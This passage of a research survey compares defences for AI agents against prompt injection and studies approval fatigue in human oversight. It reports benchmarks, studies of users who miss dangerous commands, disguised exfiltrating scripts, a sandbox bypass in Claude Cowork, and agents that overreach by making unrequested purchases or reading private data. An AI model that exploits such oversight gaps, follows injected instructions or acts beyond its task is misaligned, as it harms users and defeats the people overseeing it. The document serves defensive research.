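| Model | Basic | Basic flow control | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
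|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 39.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (62.5%) | 32.4 (62.5%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 16.4 (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 40.4 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

Basic flow control has the clearest benefit. With o3-mini, it cut the number of approval prompts by about a third without changing the completion rate, because it only removes prompts for calls that already satisfy the policy.

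Hiding data in variables helped less consistently, reducing the approval load a lot with o3-mini but not with o4-mini or GPT-5. FIDES's planner has no access to the policies, so it may open a variable it could have passed on unread, and later calls then need approval.

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA had roughly half of FIDES's load but completed slightly fewer tasks. With GPT-5, it completed about as many tasks as FIDES with less than a fifth of the load, and its TCR@0 was 72.7%, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA's load was three times FIDES's, and its TCR@0 was lower, at 42.5% compared with 50.3%. PRUDENTIA seems to need a model that can plan with the rules in mind. This is less of a concern for current agents, because GPT-4o was the only one of the four models that was not a reasoning model.

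PRUDENTIA asks the user less often than FIDES but needs more computation. With o3-mini and o4-mini, it processed roughly three to six times as much input text as FIDES on the banking, travel and workspace tasks, although it could reuse much of that text from earlier steps.

These results also change how to read earlier comparisons. Studies of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES usually report TCR@0 for the protected agent but let the unprotected agent act without restriction, which amounts to TCR@∞. Protection then seems only to reduce the number of completed tasks. But when the basic agent with o3-mini must ask before every consequential action, it completes only 24.3% of tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

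### Zero prompts on web tasks

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking the user anything. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. With each of the four models in that test, PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent.

The zero is possible because WASP has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. For both, the agent has to find the right button or text box, which the researchers labelled as trusted because the website supplies it. The agent never needs to read the untrusted post, so its context stays trusted and every click passes the check.

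More varied browsing produces approval prompts again. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 28 linked websites, built because WASP's legitimate tasks each stay on one site. In 22 of the 56 tasks, the agent has to carry information between sites, and some tasks require it to read untrusted or private content before it can choose its next step. The paper's label-tracking browser agent, also called SPIDES, needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

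Reducing the number of prompts is only useful if the agent still asks about dangerous calls. SOPGuard, which checks only whether data moves from one site to another, asked even less, with an average of 0.22 approvals, but it was much less secure, letting through 53% to 73% of attacks depending on the model.

AgentDojo's tasks also require fairly few approvals. Across its 97 tasks, even the basic agent with o3-mini needed only 48.2 interventions, or about 0.8 per completed task. In Kim and colleagues' office tasks, an agent without label tracking needed 6.7 approvals per completed task, and FLOWSH needed 1.2.

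### The perfect approver

No people answered the prompts in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed a check in runs without attacks and assumed a person would approve them. They also assumed a person would stop every consequential call that an injection caused. Under this second assumption, no attack on AgentDojo succeeds, even against the basic agent, which relies entirely on its user to catch attacks.

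The loads in the table therefore measure how often each agent asks the user at the same assumed level of security, not how secure the agents would be with real users, who may approve an attack or refuse a legitimate request. Zverev et al. and Kim et al. also assume an ideal approver. Kim et al. add that nobody has yet tested whether the details FLOWSH can show about a blocked action help people decide correctly.

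The user's answers can matter much less on other tasks. *ArguShield* (2026) describes a system that limits what agents disclose and marks doubtful values for the user to confirm. On its standard tasks, the agent succeeded 97.1% of the time when a simulated user approved every request and 92.9% when the user refused them all. A simulated user who approved at most one value released about 41% fewer values with no loss of success, so many of the requests probably concerned data that the task did not need. *ArguShield* notes that this simulation does not replace a study of real users.

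### Why PRUDENTIA does not offer blanket declassification

PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse untrusted data but does not let her declassify private data, which would make it releasable in general. Kolluri and colleagues rejected this option because whether to release data often depends on the situation. If the user declassified the note about her knee operation so that the agent could arrange sick leave, the agent could later send it to anyone. If she instead approves a single email, she sees the recipient and the occasion, and the note stays private afterwards.

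Endorsing an email of instructions carries less of this risk, since the user is only vouching for text that she wants the agent to follow. But it can still lead to disclosures, because PRUDENTIA, like FLOWSH, lets data go out under trusted action alone. After the user endorses the to-do list, the context stays trusted, so the agent can carry out an item such as "send the salary file to the consultant" without another prompt, even if the consultant is not a permitted reader.

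A designer could remove this exemption and check the recipients every time. Kim and colleagues suggest this to catch leaks the model causes by mistake, but warn that it may require more approvals on ordinary tasks.

### Recovering without a prompt

Kravchenko and colleagues take a different approach with APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra). When a call fails its check, APPA searches for permitted ways to make it acceptable and offers them to the agent. Depending on the problem, the agent may be able to:

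- complete a required earlier step, such as logging a legal clearance;
- have an approved program remove the sensitive parts of the data;
- move the risky reading into a disposable branch, a temporary copy of the conversation;
- ask an authority to permit this one call.

The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, so only the last option can lead to an approval prompt.

A disposable branch keeps labels from spreading too far. In one test task, the agent replies to a public forum thread and then files an internal ticket. The agent can read the thread in a branch without tainting the main conversation, and return only values in a predefined format, such as a version number.

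This works only if the answer fits a fixed form, so a branch cannot return the free text of a to-do list this way. A hijacked branch can also still return a permitted but false value. Whoever configures the system has to decide whether to trust such answers, and that decision replaces the prompt the user would otherwise have seen.

These recovery options greatly increase the number of completed tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios of their own with GPT-5.6 Luna:

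| Version of APPA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.0% |
| Without disposable branches | 56.5% |
| Without suggested remedies | 35.0% |

No attack succeeded against any of the three versions. But Kravchenko and colleagues measured completed tasks and attacks, not how often the agent had to ask a person, so the experiment does not show that APPA reduces prompts. Disposable branches and automatic redaction probably prevent some prompts. Permission from an authority can add them, because each permission covers exactly one call. If the authority is a person, ten such calls mean ten prompts. The researchers leave approval fatigue to future work.

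## Why repeated approval stops protecting

When Kolluri and colleagues counted how often PRUDENTIA and FIDES would interrupt a user, they assumed the user would stop every harmful call. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused the one dangerous command each saw among a coding agent's routine requests.

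The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate. The term covers at least four different causes, not only tiredness, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four causes of careless approval

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. People unconsciously compare each prompt with their memory of earlier ones and give it less attention if it looks the same.

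A user may also skip reading prompts on purpose. If hundreds of prompts in a row were harmless, the next one probably is too, and reading it may not be worth the time. This is sensible when danger is rare, provided the user has judged the danger correctly.

Some prompts do not show what will happen. A user who reads every word of such a prompt still has to guess.

Finally, there is pressure to finish. A prompt interrupts a task, and clicking "allow" is the quickest way back to it.

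Each cause leads to a different prediction about when people will approve something dangerous:

| Cause | Misses should rise | Misses should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | with each similar-looking prompt, even if danger is common | after a break, or when the prompt looks different |
| Sensible response to rare danger | as dangerous prompts become rarer | when danger is common or the possible harm is large |
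| Prompts that hide their effects | for actions that look routine, from the first prompt onwards | when the prompt shows the effects |
| Pressure to finish | near a deadline or under a heavy workload | when the user has time |

These causes are hard to tell apart in everyday use because a user who has seen more prompts has usually also seen more harmless ones and is further into the day. The same problem arises with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, called alert fatigue poorly defined and split it into two hypotheses: overload from the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

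### When approving everything is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Compare a careful user who catches 90% of the dangerous prompts but wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 prompts, the expected results are:

| | Approves everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts stopped, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
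| Safe prompts refused, out of 9,990 | 0 | about 500 |
| Correct decisions | 99.9% | 95.0% |

The careful user makes fewer correct decisions, and only about one refusal in 57 is justified. Users also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because they see the delay that every needless refusal causes but may see no harm from a leaked file.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure here because it counts a short delay and a stolen password as equally bad. A better test compares the cost of reading with the harm it prevents. If a prompt is dangerous with probability *p*, reading catches the danger with probability *d*, the harm would cost *H* and reading costs *c*, then reading is worthwhile when

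*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose reading a prompt takes 15 seconds and always reveals the danger. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading is worthwhile when the harm would be worse for the user than losing 15,000 seconds of work, or a little over four hours. Approving without reading is then reasonable if the worst outcome is an overwritten scratch file, but not if the agent can reach a customer database. If the prompt is so unclear that reading catches only half the dangers, the threshold doubles to more than eight hours, which gives people more reason not to read it.

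This reasoning can go wrong even for someone who does the calculation. The user may save the 15 seconds while an employer or a customer bears the harm. An attacker can also make dangerous prompts much more common than they have been. If the agent has just read a malicious web page, 1,000 harmless prompts in the past are little evidence that the next one is safe.

Even people who are trying hard to find a danger also miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which, when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as many of the targets that did appear. It also notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, and that observers sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. *Reducing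 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the problem particularly stubborn. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in real baggage checks and cancer screening. So a user who knows that prompts are worth reading may still read them badly when nearly all of them are safe.

### Browser warnings

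Researchers studying computer warnings encountered these questions well before AI agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users of the standard version of Firefox continued past 7.2% of malware warnings. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings about a website's certificate, which a browser uses to verify the site's identity.

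The difference is partly sensible, because malware warnings were almost always correct, while a certificate warning often means only that someone misconfigured a server. Even so, the 7.2% shows that people do not ignore every security message.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue in Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common error accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users continued past 57.4% of those. Users also dismissed the most common error faster. But that error may also have been harmless more often, so these figures cannot distinguish habituation from good judgement.

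Chrome named the error in the main text of its warning. Firefox named it only in a second window, and Firefox users went ahead at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. Akhawe and Felt concluded that the second window explained the errors poorly. This suggests that the position of information in a prompt affects whether people use it.

### Isolating habituation

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, looked for habituation directly by scanning the brains of 25 people who viewed repeated security warnings. Areas related to attention habituated less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A second experiment, with 80 people, used mouse movements as a stand-in for attention and got a similar result.

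A later study also measured decisions, because less brain activity does not necessarily mean worse decisions. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked 102 students to download and rank phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as permission to charge purchases to their credit card.

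Half the students, roughly, always saw the same design. For the others, the warning changed its look each time, for example with new colours or an animation. This is how often they refused the risky apps:

| Warning design | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

About 37% of the 7,248 warnings contained a forbidden permission, so danger was not rare. The warnings stated the permission plainly, and the students knew which permissions to refuse. The two groups differed only in how the warning looked, so habituation best explains the 21-point gap between them.

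The remaining 11-point decline in the second group could have other causes. The apps were safe, so students who broke the rule suffered no harm and may have concluded that the risk was small. Some may also have wanted to get the daily task over with.

Ordinary tiredness does not explain habituation either. In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days, mixing the repeated warnings with images the participants had never seen to separate habituation from a general loss of attention. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

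Habituation can also keep people from noticing a change in a familiar message. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic tested much the same situation with AI agents. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

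Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught 6 that it allowed. These figures determine the rest by subtraction. Both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110:

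| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed, not 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

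The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

This decline is large in relative terms but explains little of the overall failure, because the testers were already missing most commands before prompts had piled up in that session. If they had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and the other 874 would still have got through.

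The testers may already have been habituated, because many programmers see similar prompts at work. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them, or failed to recognise the command as dangerous. Anthropic's results do not show which of these explanations applies.

The decline within a session also has more than one possible explanation. After 50 safe prompts, a tester has had more time to habituate, more evidence that the prompts are safe and possibly more reason to hurry. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when that command appeared. If it did not, people who click quickly might have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

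### How far the experiment applies

The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be with their own code. Testers had no files or passwords at stake, and by the formula above, people should read less when the possible harm is small. Akhawe and Felt describe a similar bias in an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings, in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The net effect is uncertain, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands people catch at work.

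Anthropic published the experiment on August 7, 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. The result supported a product change the company wanted to make, and the announcement does not give the commands, the number of testers at each stage, or the number of safe commands that the testers and the classifier refused. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so the catch rates alone do not show which reviewer was better overall. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is too wide for modest flaws in the design to explain.

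The testers were also judging commands, whereas users of an agent such as FIDES judge labelled data flows. A prompt to email a particular document to a particular person may be easier to understand than a line of code, and may appear much less often. At FLOWSH's rate of 1.2 approvals per completed task, a user would see 50 prompts over about 40 office tasks. Nobody has run the swap experiment on such a system.

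### 97% of prompts and 39% of plans

Claude Code users doing real work approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous prompt and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Claude Code users refuse about 30 in every 1,000. Some of the refused commands were probably harmless but unwanted, and the figure does not show whether the dangerous one was among the 30.

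When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. So users of the same product do push back on at least some questions.

However, plans appear less often than permission prompts and vary more, they describe what the agent intends to do, and they arrive before the user is waiting for a half-finished job. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because of security concerns. All four factors would lead users to scrutinize plans more, so the comparison cannot show which is responsible.

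The 97% also covers only prompts that people saw. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users in that mode receive no prompts, so habituation does not explain why they aren't reading them.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players knew to look for them, but the average player still missed one threat in three.

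Danger this common leaves no case for approving everything, so the sensible response to rare danger cannot explain the misses. Habituation probably had little time to develop either, because an average play included only about ten decisions. What the command looked like mattered a lot:

| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
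| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` most often, with 64.7% approving it. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", so players could tell almost nothing about its effect from the command itself. In the game, the script sent a report to an outside server. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

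The script's contents were on the screen, in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players could have found the danger, but they had to look outside the prompt while a clock was running. The result therefore shows the combined effect of an uninformative prompt and time pressure.

Players also refused many safe commands. They blocked 45% of routine requests to clear a folder of build output and 59% of requests to use a company's internal software source. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Habituation and rare danger should make people approve too much, but players erred in both directions. This suggests that many could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones, as one would expect when prompts hide what commands do.

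Players improved over their first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end of a play. Wauters sees this as a possible sign of fatigue but notes that stress from the clock running out could also explain it. The clock seems more likely because each play involves so few decisions.

The players missed about 34% of threats and Anthropic's testers missed 86%. These results don show how much of the difference came from how common the threats were, because the players also knew what to look for, saw different commands and were playing for points. A fair test would give similar people the same commands and change only the share that is dangerous.

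### Prompts that hide their effects

Real prompts have the same weakness as `npm run analyze`. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for approval. Most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which the paper identifies as the case where users get the shallowest information. Some ask only whether to allow an action and give no context.

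Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for the consequences in 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. The researchers classified 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that did not make the effects clear. The two groups overlap by at least six reports.

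One such prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in `setup.py`, whose contents the prompt does not display. Zhong and colleagues also describe a hypothetical build command that runs code from a malicious component, reads the user's login key and changes the user's settings. The prompt would show only the ordinary build command. Reading either prompt more carefully would not help, because neither contains the relevant facts.

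The 80 reports of automatic approval point to a different problem. Zhong and colleagues say these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. That explanation fits users who felt pressure to finish and perhaps judged that danger was rare.

The reports cannot show how common either problem is, because people report damage but rarely report a prompt they read carefully and refused, or one they approved unread with no ill effects. The 31 cases show that uninformative prompts can lead to harm in practice, but not how likely a user is to approve one.

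### Reviewers of agent-written code

Code review provides a longer record of the same people making decisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025.

With reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Splitting each reviewer's history in half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

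Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' submissions did not become noticeably shorter either.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was good, felt pressure to approve it as their backlog grew, or stopped inspecting it closely. They favour the last, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

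That argument is weak, because reviewers would also approve more often and comment less if the code got better and they found fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the code improved. Reviewers who assessed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed, although all three agents could have improved at once.

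The median time to complete a review also increased, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This measures the wait from submission to review, so the increase probably reflects longer queues. A heavier workload is another plausible cause of the fall in comments. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed with experience, but not that they let more bad code through.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

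Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, asked software practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time;
- 20.6% said they approve by default.

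The interviews contain examples of several causes. One participant worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and eventually, they said, "I stopped caring". They may have become habituated, or they may have reasonably concluded that the requests were safe. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. A third often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish.

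Most respondents also said they adjust their attention to the risk. 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% reported looking harder at unexpected requests. If that is true, someone who quickly approves a routine request won't necessarily miss a dangerous one. Anthropic's testing suggests otherwise, but it involved different people in a different setting.

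The survey relies on self-reports. People who no longer notice prompts may not realise how little they read, so the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful, as the researchers point out. They also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and people with strong opinions about AI agents may have been more likely to respond.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A user who approves the same kind of request 20 times may want the agent to do it, or may only want the prompt to go away. A system that learns from those clicks could permanently grant a permission that the user approved only in haste.

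### Which causes the evidence separates

The evidence for each cause comes from a different kind of study:

| Cause | Clearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Phone-app warnings that kept changing were 21 points more effective after three weeks | The same comparison with an AI agent's prompts |
| Rare danger | People missed four times as many targets in a baggage task when targets became rare | An agent experiment that varies only the share of dangerous prompts |
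| Hidden effects | Game players missed disguised scripts almost twice as often as similar threats | A version without a clock, with the effects inside the prompt |
| Pressure to finish | Practitioners describe approving requests in a hurry | Any experiment that varies only the deadline |

The evidence isolates habituation best, but only for phone apps. It also shows that rarity increases misses, though the baggage task does not separate deliberate attempts to save effort from failures of attention. For AI agents, hidden effects are the best supported of the four explanations, because the game compared different commands under the same conditions. Pressure to finish is plausible and people often report it, but none of these studies measures its effect separately.

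"Approval fatigue" describes only part of the problem. HITL load is a reasonable guide to how much habituation and interruption to expect, but it does not measure how rare the dangerous prompts are or whether the user can recognise one, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had set standing rules saw fewer prompts about unwanted actions but approved more of those actions.

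Prompts about labelled data flows have their own version of the hidden-effects problem. When the agent asks to email the receipts to the new accountant, the user can read exactly what will happen. But unless she already knows the accountant's address, she can't tell whether the address in the prompt is genuine, however carefully she reads it.

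## Fewer and clearer questions for the user

If users approve requests carelessly because prompts are too frequent and show too little, designers can prompt them less often or show more of what is at stake. Either way, the user still decides. Researchers have tested several versions of both approaches, but rarely with real people facing dangerous requests.

### Constant prompts or hidden automation

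In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended to offer either frequent approval prompts or a language model that made the decisions with little explanation or user control.

Users could not always choose which actions required their approval. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's console recorded the call as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require a prompt every time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission for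 that. Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, off by default, but it covered every tool in the session at once. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026 without access to their code, and the products may have changed since.

Michael and Roesner checked the 21 proposals for low user effort, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. No proposal had all three. PRUDENTIA came close but fell short because it relies on approvals.

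Users also have little control over the labels. They can often label their own request but not outside data or tools, and in CaMeL and FIDES the designers set the policies for everyone. A user who is happy for her accountant to see any receipt may have no way to record that preference.

### Standing rules

Users can have more say if they answer a whole class of questions in advance, for example by ruling that the agent may never delete anything. Ting Yan tested this idea in August 2026, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The assigned tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the agent attempted. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

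Each participant used one of three designs. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a language model escalated, which included all 7 overreach actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

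| | Approve each action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

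The rules rarely settled anything. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants in this group faced 245 overreach actions between them:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, approved by the user | 66, refused by the user |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Users had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

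When the agent asked, participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. These rates are not directly comparable, because people with firm views had already chosen "allow" or "never" and saw no prompt. But across all overreach actions, prompted or not, 60% ran with the rules and 40% without, a gap that the selection of prompts can't explain.

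The experiment does not show why people approved more. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups. Their earlier preferences do not fully explain the approvals either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the agent should handle certain actions. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that the agent asked about and that the same participant had said it should never take.

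"Never" rules stopped overreach, but they also blocked 11 required actions. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no required actions, because every action involving private information that day was overreach. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known in advance which actions would come up, and a rule covering all private information is a large commitment.

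After the first 100 submissions, Yan, the paper's author, recruited only for the rules group, so assignment to groups was no longer fully random. Excluding the late recruits widens the gap to 25.0 points but leaves only 16 people in the rules group.

More importantly for agent security, the agent overreached without being attacked, and some of the overreach was arguably helpful. All 31 participants with rules who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The gap does not depend on that request, since without it participants approved 61% of overreach prompts with rules and 32% when deciding on everything. The experiment shows that people let an agent go beyond its task, but it did not test whether they would notice a stranger's address in an email.

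Rules about consequences also require the system to work out which tools they cover. Yan built a prototype in which a language model classifies each tool from its description. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The experiment avoided this problem by using fixed categories that Yan had checked in advance.

### Fixed boundaries

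A sandbox reduces the number of questions by confining the programs an agent runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code. Commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt only when a command tries to go outside those limits. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, but does not give the number of users or the tasks involved.

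Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any private file it can read. Without the file limit, it could change system files and escape the sandbox.

A sandbox is good at preventing damage to files outside the working folder, but less good at controlling whether data leaves, because the same connection can be harmless or harmful. For example, Kim and colleagues note that fetching a public web page is usually fine unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of permitted sites must either allow or block both requests.

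This weakness caused a leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside researcher's report, which showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function, was on the approved list. Anthropic's fix admits only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Its engineers now think of approving a site as granting every function the site offers, not just permitting a destination, which is close to the older, operating-system meaning of "capability".

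Data labels can help here, because they distinguish requests that a list of sites cannot. Kim and colleagues compared their label-tracking shell, FLOWSH, with three sandboxes on office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each system had to request approval for every call it could not guarantee to be safe, and a simulated perfect approver answered. Each cell gives approvals per completed task, followed by the completion rate:

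| System | Office tasks | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 6.7 (96.1%) | 9.7 (77.5%) |
| Standard sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's | 5.7 (76.5%) | 10.0 (64.4%) |
| Strict sandbox | 0 (47.1%) | 0 (1.9%) |
| FLOWSH | 1.2 (88.2%) | 0.4 (67.8%) |

On these terms the standard sandbox saved few approvals on office tasks and none on Terminal-Bench. The contrast with Anthropic's 84% suggests that much of a sandbox's saving comes from running actions it cannot guarantee are safe, though the tasks and how prompts were counted also differed. The extra risk may be modest. In a separate test with nobody approving actions, 3 of 39 attacks succeeded against the standard sandbox and none of 40 against FLOWSH.

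In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the injection reached the model, FLOWSH's first approval request was also about the attack. But Kim and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the injection, so a dangerous request was nearly certain to follow. *Trident* (2026) tested an agent whose planner rarely proposed the attacker's action. In one set of attacked runs, the agent asked for approval about once per run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. Better earlier defences make dangerous prompts rarer, and that rarity makes people more likely to miss them.

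Some users may be better off without the option to make exceptions. Anthropic expected Claude Code's users, mostly developers, to understand a command before approving it, but did not expect this of people doing office work in Cowork. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands the sandbox applies to, so a tired user can let a command run outside it with one click. Cowork originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the part that handles interaction with the user out of the virtual machine, because a failure at startup made Cowork unusable, but code still runs inside it.

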